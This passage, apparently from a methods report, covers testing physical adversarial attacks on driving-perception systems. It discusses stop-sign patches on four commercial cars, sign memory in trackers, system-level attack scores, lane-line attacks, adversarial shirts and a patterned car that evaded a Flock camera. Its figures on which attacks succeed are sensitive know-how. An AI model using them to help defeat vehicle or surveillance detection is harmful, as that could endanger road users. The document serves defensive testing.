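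The original result of no violations also depends on hard braking. At 35 mph, a car stops in about 20 m if it brakes at 6 m/s², but needs 36 m at 3.4 m/s². When the researchers switched to the gentler rate, the original YOLOv5 attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware.AI's. A system-level score therefore applies only to the settings used in the test.

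The simulation may also have understated the patches' effect, because it deleted each detection independently at random. A detector that misses 65% of frames independently has about an 8% chance of missing any given six in a row. On a real road, misses may cluster because glare or an awkward angle can last a second or more, and clustered misses are more likely to make a tracker drop the sign.

Some published attacks had system-level effects without any redesign. A simulated car hit a pedestrian wearing a patterned T-shirt in 47% of runs on average, and in 82% when the pedestrian wore a redesigned version. The collision table has no results for a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so we don't know how much either shirt raised the collision rate.

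### Three attacks on four commercial cars

Many of the same researchers later tested products. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four 2023 or 2024 cars. They label the cars C1 to C4 and disclose only that these are four of five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both.

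The team chose three published sign-hiding methods that had already worked on unfamiliar models in the physical world: RP2, from the sticker group led by Eykholt, SIB from 2019 and FTE from 2022. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them. In the original test conditions, the rebuilt RP2 hid the sign in 60.5% of frames (63.5% published), SIB in 84.5% (60.5% published) and FTE in 98.7% (98.8% published). The team computed each patch on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. With five pairs of car and sign, this made 30 combinations, and the team ran each three times.

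They tested on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 m from the sign, too far away to detect a clean one, and drove past at 5 mph. The attack succeeded if the dashboard didn't show a stop sign before the car passed it, or didn't show a speed limit as the car passed. All four cars recognised the clean signs on every run.

| Car | Sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
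| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 runs | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Transfer rate in the original paper | | 18.9% | 46.1% | 89.8% |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations worked, a rate of 6.67%, while the original papers' transfer rates average 51.6%. Both hid the stop sign from C2 on all three runs. One was RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN, for which the original paper suggested a rate below 20%. FTE had the best published transfer rate, so a team choosing patches by that measure would have tried it first. It had also fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original study, but it failed in all 30 of its runs here.

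The two averages have different units, since the original papers counted frames and this study counted drives past a sign. Three runs are also too few to estimate the rate for any one combination precisely. Wang's team estimated that 30 attempts per sign would take at least ten hours per car, and the lighting would have changed completely by then.

They also describe the results as covering at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. They got that figure by adding up all the sales of five brands, one of which they didn't test, and it holds only if every model from a brand behaves like the one tested. With two C2 failures and four cars, the results are better evidence that products differ than of how the whole market would perform.

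The dashboard test is a system-level test of a warning function. A separate measurement is needed to show whether a car that brakes for stop signs would have stopped.

### Cars that remember signs

To find out why so few patches worked, Wang's team parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the place where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved on every run as if the sign were still there. The stop sign stayed on the display until the car passed the sign's position, and the speed limit appeared when the car reached the position of the speed limit sign. C1 did not retain the stop sign on any run.

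Ordinary trackers keep a lost object for at most about three seconds. These three cars seem to store a sign's location until they have passed it, which is called spatial memorization. A patch meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work throughout the approach, because the car stores the sign once it has detected it for long enough. For the same reason, a fake sign can succeed even if the car detects it for only part of the approach, as long as that one detection lasts long enough.

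But memory can't fully explain the 28 failures. None of the six patches worked on C1, which has no such memory, and the only car that any patch fooled was C2, which does. Differences between the cars' detectors and the surrogates probably matter as well.

### Scores for hiding and faking a sign

Wang's group defined two scores that account for the effect of memory and can be calculated from ordinary detector tests. SysHA estimates the chance of hiding a real sign throughout an approach, and SysAA estimates the chance of making a fake one appear.

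Suppose the detector can detect a clean sign from distance *d*, the car travels at speed *v*, and the system stores a sign in memory once it has detected it for a time *t*. The car covers *vt* metres in that time, so the approach contains *m* = *d*/(*vt*) separate chances to store the sign. A hiding attack must succeed at every one. If the chances are independent, the probability that it does is the product of its success rates at each.

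Testers usually measure success in distance ranges that don't match these chances. If there are *n* equal ranges, each contains *m*/*n* chances, so the success rate *f*ᵢ in range *i* enters the product *m*/*n* times:

SysHA = ∏ *f*ᵢ^(*d*/(*nvt*)).

A fake sign fails only if it fails at every chance. With *g*ᵢ as the rate at which the fake sign fools the detector in range *i*,

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − *g*ᵢ)^(*d*/(*nvt*)).

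As an example, the table below covers the RP2 patch on YOLOv2 over the last 30 m, split into six ranges. The speed is 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and the memory threshold is half a second. The car travels 6.7 m in that time, so it has about 4.5 chances to remember the sign, and the exponent is 5/6.7, or 0.75. The clean-sign figures come from the 2023 study, which reports the same rates for the patch and starts its nearest range at 4 m.

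| Distance | Patched sign missed | Clean sign missed | Patched rate to the power 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 0% | 0.52 |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 0% | 0.18 |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 28.7% | 0.34 |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 68.7% | 0.73 |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The patched rates average 56.8%, but multiplying the values in the last column gives a SysHA of about 2%. The patch is so weak between 5 and 15 m that a car with memory would almost certainly register the sign there.

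SysHA depends heavily on the memory threshold, and nobody outside the manufacturers knows its value. The parked-car experiment shows only that one second is enough. In this example, SysHA is 15% with a threshold of one second and practically zero with a threshold of 0.05 seconds. Wang and colleagues therefore average over thresholds from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph, which gives 6.6% for this patch. By the same method, SIB falls from a mean of 87.1% to 45.1%, and FTE from 47.5% to 5.2%.

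Speed also affects how often an attack succeeds, because a car at 5 mph has six times as many chances to store a sign in memory as a car at 30 mph. With a half-second threshold, the formula gives SIB about a 50% chance of hiding a sign from its own target model at 30 mph, but only 1.5% at 5 mph. The rooftop tests may therefore have understated how often these patches would work at normal road speeds.

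Under the same assumptions, faking a sign is easier than hiding one. If a fake sign fools the detector only 10% of the time in every range, SysAA at 30 mph is 38%. Ranking attacks by their per-frame success rate can therefore put them in the wrong order. On its own target model, SIB's method for hiding signs had about three times the average per-frame success rate of its method for faking them, but its system score was lower, at 45.1% compared with 87.6%.

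Later tests on cars support this. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) made two commercial cars display nonexistent signs in 97% of runs. They drove past ten times in each scenario and cleared the car's memory between runs.

#### What happens if the chances are not independent

Multiplying the rates assumes that success at one distance is independent of success at another. In practice, a patch may work at every distance on one run and fail at every distance on the next, depending on how the sunlight hits it. If outcomes are perfectly linked, the chance of hiding the sign throughout equals the attack's lowest success rate in any range, which is 10% for RP2 instead of 2%. If the patch tends to fail at different distances on different runs, the chance can fall to zero. For the fake sign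 with a 10% rate in every range, perfectly linked outcomes reduce its overall chance of success from 38% to 10%.

SysHA also assumes that the patch's chance of getting through one memory period equals the share of frames in which it hides the sign. Suppose the patch hides the sign in 10% of frames, independently, so SysHA puts that chance at 10%. If the car needs ten detections in a row to remember the sign, it gets them only 35% of the time, and the patch gets through the other 65%. If a single detection is enough, the patch has almost no chance.

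Testers with frame-by-frame recordings can avoid both assumptions by applying the tracker's or memory's rule to each recorded approach and counting the approaches in which the car fails to register the sign in time. SysHA is more useful for published results that give only averages by distance.

#### Adding the braking point

SysHA counts an attack as failed even if the system detects the sign only briefly at 5 m. That is reasonable for a dashboard display, but 5 m is too late for a car that has to stop. At 30 mph, even hard braking takes 15 m, so only the ranges beyond 15 m matter. Multiplying the values in those three rows gives the RP2 patch a 73% chance of hiding the sign until it is too late to stop, compared with a 2% chance of hiding it for the whole approach.

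The same calculation gives 76% for the clean sign, because YOLOv2 rarely detects any sign that far away. A car with this detector would usually run the stop sign at 30 mph with or without the patch, so a system score needs a benign baseline just as a frame score does.

SysAA has the same limitation. In simulated drives by Ma and colleagues, their own fake stop sign made the car stop every time, while three older kinds never did in ten runs each. They say the older kinds failed because the car recognised them only at short distances and had too little time to respond.

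### Benchmark accuracy and lane keeping

Lane keeping allows a more direct comparison, because testers can measure how far the car drifts. Lane detection benchmarks usually score the share of points on a detected line that lie within 20 pixels of the true line. This score gives points near the horizon the same weight as points just ahead of the car, although the nearer points matter more for steering. It also penalises a line that is slightly offset but parallel to the lane, even though that line would still guide the car well enough.

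*On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Sato and Chen, 2021) compares four models on this benchmark and in simulated highway driving. The driving tests used OpenPilot's steering, and an attack succeeded if it moved the car at least 0.735 m in the intended direction within 2.5 seconds, enough to touch the lane line. The table gives the results for an attack that adds a misleading painted line to the road.

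| Model | Accuracy on clean roads | Accuracy with the added line | Attack success when driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94% | 78% | 90% |
| SCNN | 89% | 72% | 58% |
| UltraFast | 87% | 58% | 83% |
| PolyLaneNet | 72% | 68% | 30% |

LaneATT was the most accurate model with and without the attack, but it was the easiest to push out of its lane. PolyLaneNet was the least accurate on clean roads and the hardest to push. The two tests used different road footage, which may account for some of the reversal, and PolyLaneNet's tendency to draw straight lines is an advantage on highways. Without an attack, the models strayed from the human driver's path on 5% to 30% of drives. Those figures can't serve as a benign baseline because the attack results compare the car with its own unattacked path.

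In the follow-up study, *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, Sato and Chen (2022) used the same footage to measure accuracy and the car's largest drift from the lane centre in 100 short scenarios. On clean roads the correlation between the two was between −0.57 and −0.65, depending on the model. Drift is an error, so a negative correlation means that the car stayed closer to the centre when accuracy was higher. Sato and Chen seem to misread the sign when they conclude that improving accuracy may have made driving worse. Under attack the correlation was between −0.27 and 0.08, so accuracy was almost useless for predicting the effect of an attack, although it was a fair guide to ordinary driving.

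They also propose a score that takes less computation and does follow the driving result. It calculates the steering response to a single frame, assumes perfect lane detection for the next few frames, and records how far the car drifts. Under attack, this score correlated with the full simulation at 0.93 to 0.97. Part of that correlation arises because the frames came from simulated drives in which the attack had already moved the car. Still, a component score probably works better when it measures the error the steering will respond to rather than the number of misplaced pixels.

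More recent work has found a similar gap without patches. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found that prediction errors on recorded data correlated even less with driving performance in simulation than earlier studies had reported. A score based on the model's uncertainty improved the correlation by more than 13%. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) compares offline scores with runs on a vehicle. For the camera model, none of the five disturbances that caused the largest average prediction error were among the five that caused the most driving failures. For the lidar model, at most two of the five were.

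### Closed-loop tests on small vehicles

A closed-loop test can still produce a component-level score. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, March 2026) describes attacks on small camera-guided vehicles moving at 1 to 2 m/s. Each run had five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack, and the researchers ran each attack ten times. The table gives average results for some of the attacks, with steering deviation on the controller's own scale.

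| Attack | Steering deviation | Processing time per frame | Frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | – | – |
| Pixel changes computed in one step | 0.27 | +24% | −21% |
| Pixel changes computed in ten steps | 0.42 | +3,360% | −69% |
| Fake lane lines projected on the floor | 0.27 | −7% | +4% |
| Artificially delayed frames | 0.07 | +1,317% | −75% |

The vehicle's own computer calculated the pixel changes during the drive, so the ten-step attack severely slowed the vehicle's processing. The larger steering deviation under that attack may come partly from the vehicle acting on old frames. A printed patch requires no computation on the vehicle, so the projected lines are the better guide to what a physical artifact can do.

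Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that steering deviation, processing time and frame rate are proxies. They didn't measure the vehicles' true paths, lane departures or collisions. Two attacks with the same average deviation of 0.27 could have very different results if one makes the steering wobble around the right path and the other pushes it steadily to one side. An overhead camera or tape on the floor would have been enough to tell them apart. Each run starts with five seconds without an attack, a practice worth copying because it reveals a low battery or a badly aligned camera.

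### Why component scores are still worth keeping

The main argument for keeping frame scores, even if only the car's behaviour matters for safety, is that they help testers locate faults. In a survey of people who test driving systems, *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), one respondent said that system-level outcomes are easy to obtain but "it is hard to find what part went wrong". A car that runs a patched stop sign may have missed the sign, tracked it too late or assigned it to another road, and each fault needs a different repair. Stocco and colleagues compare testing a model alone to unit testing in ordinary software, which finds faulty parts before anyone assembles the product.

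Component tests also take much less effort per result. One drive past a sign produces a single system result but dozens or hundreds of frames. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) finds offline testing inadequate as a replacement, but looks for conditions in which the two agree so that testers can save effort by testing offline there. A team could use frame scores to discard patches that don't affect the detector at any relevant distance, after checking on a few drives that such patches don't affect the car either.

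Memory may be protecting a car whose detector is weak, and a software update could shorten that memory without changing the detector. A team that recorded only "the car stopped" would have no warning. The protection can also disappear without an update, for example if a parked truck blocks the sign until the car is 20 m away, leaving only the distances at which the patch works best. Wang and his co-authors say they don't want their system scores to replace the older ones.

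System scores can also mislead. Another respondent in the survey described a driving system that had few collisions because it often braked hard, which could cause other vehicles to rear-end it.

### Reporting both scores

The system result should decide whether the car passes, and the component results should help explain why. The two should be reported separately, because averaging them into one score would hide both. The report for one test case could look like the table below, which uses invented numbers for a 25 mph approach to a stop sign.

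| Measure | Clean sign | Patched sign |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the line without stopping | 0 of 20 runs | 5 of 20 runs |
| Braked hard without need | 0 of 20 runs | 1 of 20 runs |
| Distance from the line when braking began, median of runs that stopped | 38 m | 24 m |
| Average braking needed from that point | 1.6 m/s² | 2.6 m/s² |
| Frames missed at 30–40 m | 4% | 71% |
| Frames missed at 20–30 m | 1% | 48% |
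| Frames missed at 10–20 m | 0% | 12% |
| Longest unbroken gap in detection, median | 0.1 s | 1.3 s |

The attack gain at system level is 25 percentage points, counted in runs. The braking rows show that the patch also affected the 15 runs in which the car stopped, which a pass rate alone would miss. In the frame rows, the detector recovers only in the last 20 m, which suggests that long-range detection is the problem, so a team would look there first. If the car had crossed the line despite detecting the sign in nearly every frame, the tracker, planner or brakes would be the more likely cause, as planning was in most of Apollo's unsafe runs with the hesitating pedestrian.

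The report also has to state the software version, the speed, any known tracking or memory settings, and which surrogate or target model produced the frame figures. Frame figures from a surrogate run on a separate camera's footage don't show what the car's own detector picked up.

If the team keeps the frame-by-frame detections, it can later replay them through a new tracker or memory rule without going back to the test track. The replay is reliable only until the new software would have braked or steered differently. After that, the car would have been somewhere else, so the recording no longer shows what its camera would have seen.

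## Running field tests that others can repeat

Suppose a printed patch on a stop sign makes a car drive through a junction without stopping in 12 of 20 approaches. Testers can check that result in three ways. Repeating the test means using the same car, patch and track again. Reproducing it means taking the same patch to another site and using another car of the same model and software version. Replicating it means printing a new patch from the specification and testing that. Other fields use these words differently, and the Association for Computing Machinery swapped its definitions of "reproducing" and "replicating" in 2020, so a test report that uses these terms should also state what the team kept the same and what it changed.

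The three checks expose different problems. If the result changes when the same team repeats the test, the likely causes are the light, the approach path or variation in the car's software. If it changes only at another site, the background or the different car used there may be responsible. If it changes only with a new print, either the printing went wrong or the first print had an accidental feature that affected the result. The checks make sense in this order because a failed replication elsewhere means little if the original test does not repeat on its own track.

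### Remaking a patch from a published picture

Niederhut (2023), in *Area is all you need*, tried to replicate three published clothing patterns designed to hide the wearer from a person detector. Working without the original files, Niederhut took screenshots of the patterns from the papers and had a vendor print them on shirts. One person wore each shirt on a residential pavement, 2 m from a phone camera, and turned about 20 degrees each way. This gave about 200 video frames per shirt.

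| Shirt | Published success on YOLOv2 | Success when remade | YOLOv2 confidence | Faster R-CNN confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard (control) | – | 0% | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Adversarial T-shirt | 63% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Invisibility Cloak | 50% | 0% | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| InvisibiliTee | No physical test | 0% | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Niederhut's own pattern | – | 89% | 0.05 | 0.87 |

Each success rate is the share of frames in which YOLOv2 missed the wearer. None of the three remade patterns hid the wearer from YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN.

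Niederhut names three possible sources of error: detail lost between the figure, the screenshot and the print; a pattern of the wrong size or orientation; and mistakes in repeating the pattern across the fabric. There was a size error. The vendor could not guarantee print sizes, and the remade T-shirt patch looked smaller on the wearer than the original. In a separate test of Niederhut's own patch, printing it at about half the area cut its success rate from 43% to 22%, so a size error could explain part of the loss.

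Niederhut also suspects that the papers contained shrunken copies of the patterns. As evidence, the study reports that reducing the test images to a quarter of their width and height cut the success rate of Niederhut's own pattern from 89% to 7%. But reducing the images shrinks the person along with the pattern, whereas printing from a low-resolution source blurs the pattern and leaves it at full size. A more direct test would have been to print a screenshot of Niederhut's pattern from the finished paper on a shirt and compare it with the shirt made from the original file.

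The 89% result shows that the camera and detector could register a successful attack, but not that a pattern can survive the screenshot route, because Niederhut's pattern didn't go through it. The season had also changed before Niederhut filmed the remade shirts. The figures for the control shirt are identical to those from the earlier experiment, which suggests that Niederhut reused the old recordings instead of filming the control again in the new light.

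The study is therefore good evidence that a picture in a paper is not enough to remake an artifact, though only weak evidence that the original attacks never worked. It also shows the value of recording confidence scores. The remade Invisibility Cloak had a 0% success rate, yet it lowered Faster R-CNN's confidence from 0.98 to 0.73.

### Specifying the artifact

A specification should let another team make a new print and check that it matches. The table gives an example for a patch on a 30-inch stop sign, with illustrative tolerances.

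| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Source file | 3,000 × 3,000 pixel image, with a checksum (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) |
| Printing | Printer model, ink, colour profile and driver settings, with automatic scaling off |
| Material | Matte white vinyl with a matte laminate, by product name |
| Size | 300 × 300 mm, measured after printing, within 1 mm |
| Colours | Instrument readings from 24 colour squares printed beside the patch |
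| Position | Patch centre 100 mm below the sign's centre, rotated by less than 1 degree |
| Wear | Scan before and after each session; retire the print if a colour shifts by 5 units on the standard colour-difference scale or an edge lifts |

The colour readings matter because printed colours can differ noticeably from those in the file, as they did on Shrestha's decals. Someone making a second print should therefore try to match the measured colours of the first print rather than the colours in the file.

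Printing several copies at once lets the team test at least two, to see whether the result depends on a particular copy, and keep another in the dark as a reference for fading. A team worried about misuse can share the file with other test laboratories under an agreement instead of publishing it.

### Holding the scene still in the laboratory

Even with the right print, a small change in light or position can reverse a result. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, measured these effects by holding nearly everything else constant. They mounted a camera on a rail and locked its focus, exposure and white balance. A Plexiglas sheet holding a 2-inch patch stood five inches in front of the camera, with a green vase behind the sheet.

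The researchers used five distances for the vase, two positions and two bulbs, which made 20 scenes. They recorded the vase without a patch first, then with a square of white office paper and with three computed patches. After letting the bulb warm up for 30 seconds, they ran YOLOv2 on 500 frames of each scene.

With the vase in the centre, 10 inches behind the sheet, YOLOv2 detected it in every frame under either bulb without a patch. One computed patch hid the vase in 94% of frames under a halogen bulb but in none under an LED bulb, although nobody touched the patch between recordings. Under the LED, another patch hid the vase in 95% of frames when the patch and vase were lined up, and in none when the vase stood slightly to the right. The white square hid the vase in only 9% of frames when lined up with it, so covering part of the vase does not explain the whole difference.

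Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero score each patch by its attack gain, averaged over all the scenes:

*S* = (1/|*E*|) Σ (*f*₀ − *f*ₚ) / *n*.

*E* is the set of scenes, *n* is the number of frames in each, and *f*₀ and *f*ₚ are the numbers of detections without and with the patch. The three computed patches scored 0.54, 0.42 and 0.14. Plain white office paper scored 0.24, better than one of the computed patches.

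The score has some flaws that another team should avoid. It counts detections instead of frames, and in one scene YOLOv2 drew two boxes on the vase in nearly every frame, for a total of 955 detections in 500 frames. Counting each frame at most once would raise that patch's score from 0.42 to about 0.47. The researchers also recorded the no-patch baseline only with the vase in the centre and reused it for scenes where the vase was off-centre.

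The 500 frames also provide less information than their number suggests, because successive frames of a motionless scene are nearly identical. As a result, in 68 of the 80 combinations of patch and scene, the number of detections was within 30 of either 0 or 500. Removing the patch, sticking it back on and recording again would have revealed more than extra frames. The rig is useful for finding which details of mounting and lighting matter, but results from a small patch a few inches from a wide-angle lens are poor evidence about a sign 20 m from a car.

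In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) displayed patches on a flat screen instead of sticking them on, so they could switch patches without moving the screen, the target or the camera. The targets were six life-size cardboard figures of celebrities, in a laboratory with controlled light. They tested distances from 2 to 9 m and viewing angles up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees up or down. For each patch, they averaged the detector's highest score from each frame and compared the result with the scores for a black screen and for random noise.

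Those baselines were necessary because the detector's scores for the figures generally fell with distance even when the screen was black or showed noise. The computed patches' effect generally weakened with distance but jumped erratically at some distances. Bagley and colleagues suggest losses in the camera and ambient lighting as possible causes, although they controlled the lighting. Moving the camera away and returning it to the same distance several times would show whether a jump recurs there or is random.

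The screen also leaves out much of what makes field tests difficult. A patch shown on it has no ink errors and doesn't darken in shade as a print does, because the screen emits its own light. The researchers dropped the penalty for unprintable colours when computing their own patches. Cardboard figures also don't walk or bend. When the researchers tested real people, the poses matched only approximately, and they warn against directly comparing the scores of corresponding frames. It makes sense to compare many patterns quickly on the screen, then print the best few and check whether their order holds.

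Bagley's group also tried the patches on other detectors in the physical setup, but says the results "were not good enough to be reported". A test report should include such failures so that the next team knows how far a patch transfers and doesn't repeat the same tests.

### The procedure at the track

On a track, testers fix what they can control and don't want to study, such as the software version, the sign's height and the target speed. They measure what they can't control, mainly the light and the car's actual path. They vary on purpose whatever the conclusion is supposed to cover, which usually includes more than one copy of the print and more than one day. For the stop sign, the work could go in this order:

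1. **Mount the signs.** Prepare a separate sign for each artifact and fit them all to the same bracket, so that nobody has to peel off a patch between runs. Check the height, tilt and rotation each time, and take a photograph from a marked spot.
2. **Survey the site.** Measure the positions of the sign, the stop line and the lane. Photograph the approach from every 10 m, because the background can matter as much as the patch. Remove or cover anything else that could make the car stop.
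3. **Measure the light.** Take a reading in lux at the face of the sign before each run, and record the time, so that anyone can work out where the sun was. Include a grey card and a colour chart in one photograph per block of runs.
4. **Set the path and speed.** Mark the centre of the lane and the point where the car must have reached its target speed. At 25 mph, driving 1 mph too fast lengthens the braking distance by about 8%. At 20 m, driving half a metre to one side changes the viewing angle by about 1.4 degrees.
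5. **Make benign runs.** Drive past the bare post and then past the clean sign, before the patched runs and again after them. If the car fails on the clean sign at the end of the day but not at the start, something other than the patch has changed.
6. **Randomise the order.** Group the runs into short blocks that each contain every artifact once, and shuffle the order within each block.
7. **Synchronise the logs.** Set every device to satellite time, or flash a light that all the cameras can see. At 25 mph, a clock error of a tenth of a second shifts a detection by 1.1 m. Record the car's position, speed and braking, the driver's inputs, the dashboard and the view through the windscreen.
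8. **Apply the stopping rules.** Decide the number of runs in advance, along with the reasons for discarding one, such as a wrong speed or a driver touching the brake. Judge whether a run is valid before looking at its result.

Testers drive the car past the bare post to check whether it stops from memory. A car that stored a clean sign's location on an earlier approach may stop at a patched sign that it never detected. If the car stops at the bare post, the testers have to find a way to clear its memory before continuing.

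Short blocks help because a session can easily last longer than the suitable light, a problem that also limited the rooftop tests of commercial cars. Comparing artifacts within a block of perhaps 15 minutes limits the effect of the sun's movement, although a passing cloud can still change the light. If the lux readings within a block differ by more than a preset limit, the team should repeat the whole block.

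Deciding the number of runs in advance keeps a team from stopping at the first failure and attributing it to the attack. Suppose a patch has no effect, and the car fails on 10% of approaches with or without it. A team that keeps driving until it sees a failure has an 88% chance of getting one within 20 runs, and a video of that run would look like a successful attack.

Before testing, the team must close the track, keep people on foot away from the approach, and have a trained driver ready to take over. New cases should start at low speed. At 25 mph, a driver who takes a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 20 m to stop, so a driver who has to protect a target must often intervene before the car has clearly failed. If the junction is empty, the driver can let the car cross the line, which gives a clear result without endangering anyone. After the session, the team should remove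 or cover the altered signs.

### Driving robots and standard targets

People can't steer or hold a speed precisely enough for some of these tests, so a robot drives the car. It turns the steering wheel with a motor, presses the pedals with actuators, and follows a recorded path using corrected satellite positions and motion sensors. In its pedestrian-braking protocols from the early 2020s, Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, required the car to stay within 5 cm of its planned path and no more than 0.5 km/h above the target speed until the safety system acted. A 5 cm sideways error changes the viewing angle to an object 20 m away by only 0.14 degrees.

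The same protocols required more than 2,000 lux for daytime tests and ruled out driving towards or away from the sun in direct sunlight. Those rules make results from different laboratories easier to compare, but they exclude the low-sun conditions that a stop-sign suite needs. The team then has to set its own limits, such as limits on the sun's height and its angle to the road.

A robot can also interfere with the system under test. Some cars suppress automatic braking when the accelerator is pressed firmly, because they treat this as a sign that the driver wants to continue. If the car steers and brakes itself, the robot should bring it to the starting point and then release the controls. Testers should also make a few clean runs with a human driver to check that the robot does not change the result.

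The other road users in such tests are soft dummies. Computer-controlled platforms carry or pull many of them so that they arrive when the car does. The ISO 19206 series specifies these targets, with separate parts for pedestrians, cars and cyclists. A target has to resemble the real thing to each kind of sensor, so the requirements cover radar and infrared reflections as well as size, shape and colour. The car target that Euro NCAP uses is a printed cover over foam panels, which separate when a car hits them and can be put back together.

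Standard targets let a laboratory reproduce a test without borrowing equipment, but they represent only one appearance. A manufacturer can tune its software to the standard dummy. In the IIHS tests, reflective strips caused failures that the usual outfit did not reveal. Dressing a dummy in an adversarial shirt or a reflective jacket changes the properties that the standard controls, so the specification should cover the clothing as well as the dummy. The benign runs should use ordinary clothing of the same cut and material. Repeated collisions also wear the targets, so testers need to inspect them and recheck their reflective properties.

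### How biometric testers group attacks

Testers of face and fingerprint recognition have a more settled practice for comparing physical attacks. In a presentation attack, someone presents an artifact, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a silicone fingertip, to the sensor. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing whether systems detect such attacks, groups artifacts made by the same method into one species, even if they copy different people. For example, silicone fingertips cast from 20 people with one recipe are one species.

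The standard's main measure is the attack presentation classification error rate, the share of attacks from one species that the system classifies as genuine. Testers report it for each species separately. When they summarise attacks that take a similar level of effort, they use the rate for the worst species instead of the average. The following invented results show why:

| Species | Attacks | Classified as genuine | Error rate |
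|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Video on a phone | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Silicone mask | 50 | 30 | 60% |

The pooled error rate of 8% hides a serious weakness to masks. A developer could lower the pooled rate by testing more photographs, but the error rate for masks would still be 60%. The standard also requires reporting the error rate for genuine users, because a system could stop every attack by rejecting everyone.

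NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation Part 10* (2023) tested 82 programs from 45 developers on nine types of attack. Some programs were good at detecting two or three types, but none detected all nine. A single average would have made it hard for a buyer to tell which attacks a product could detect.

A stop-sign suite can use the same grouping. Patches computed by one method and printed on one material would form a species, with several designs and several copies of each. Spray paint and bags would be separate species. If the car fails on half the patches from one method and on none from the others, the report should give both results. The main difficulty is time, because driving past a sign takes minutes and showing a photograph to a camera takes seconds, so a driving suite will usually have fewer runs per species and less certain rates. In both fields, a low error rate for the tested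 species is weak evidence about a new one.

### A patterned car and a Flock camera

Public demonstrations can reveal a new kind of attack but often lack the controls needed to explain it. In August 2026, at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas, security researcher Bill Swearingen had a 2009 Toyota Yaris driven past a Flock Safety roadside camera. A computer-generated pattern covered the car, which the YouTube car channel Donut Media had helped prepare. Flock's cameras read number plates and also identify vehicles by features such as model and colour.

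TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes Swearingen as concluding, "We proved it was effective." He said he had run about 31 million tests beforehand and could defeat all 11 open-source detection programs he had tried. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* reported that the camera recorded the car but apparently did not classify it as one, and cautioned that this was a single test and its video was not yet public. A week later, Cluley (2026), in *An "invisible" car?*, wrote that Swearingen had shown how such patterns can "successfully prevent" cameras from detecting vehicles. Swearingen also had a product to promote, since the project's Kickstarter page showed a T-shirt with the pattern, according to Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*.

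Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes a video in which the camera identified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with over 90% confidence. According to Swearingen, the camera saves a picture only if its confidence is at least 75%. When the pattern covered only the body, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera kept triggering until the team covered the windows too.

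This shows that a fully covered car can get past a Flock camera at least once. The bare-car run is a useful benign baseline because it confirms that the camera was working. The body wrap's failure shows that success against 11 open-source programs did not guarantee success against the product.

The demonstration doesn't establish that the pattern caused the final result. Covering the windows may have hidden a feature that the software uses to recognise a car, so plain vinyl might have had the same effect. Carscoops doesn't report the number of passes, so nobody can calculate a success rate from its account. It also omits the distance, speed, lighting and camera software version. The 75% threshold comes from Swearingen, not Flock.

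A follow-up could separate the possible causes with five versions of the same car:

| Version | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Bare car | Whether the camera works in these conditions |
| Only the windows covered, in plain vinyl | The effect of hiding the glass |
| Body and windows in plain vinyl | The effect of covering the whole car |
| Body and windows in a random pattern with the same colours | The effect of any busy pattern |
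| Body and windows in the computed pattern | Whether the computed pattern adds anything |

Wrapping a car takes too long for the team to change the wrap between runs, so it could instead use five cars of the same model and colour and send them past the camera in random order. Covered windows block the driver's view, so the test would need a closed site and cars that could be towed or driven remotely. If the camera missed the plain-vinyl car as often as the patterned one, the 31 million tests would have contributed nothing to the result.

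## Deciding how many runs are needed and what they show

Suppose a car approaches a patched stop sign ten times, and its detector misses the sign in half of the 2,000 recorded frames. That 50% could be a precise estimate of the miss rate or a nearly useless one, depending on how the misses are spread over the ten approaches.

### Counting runs instead of frames

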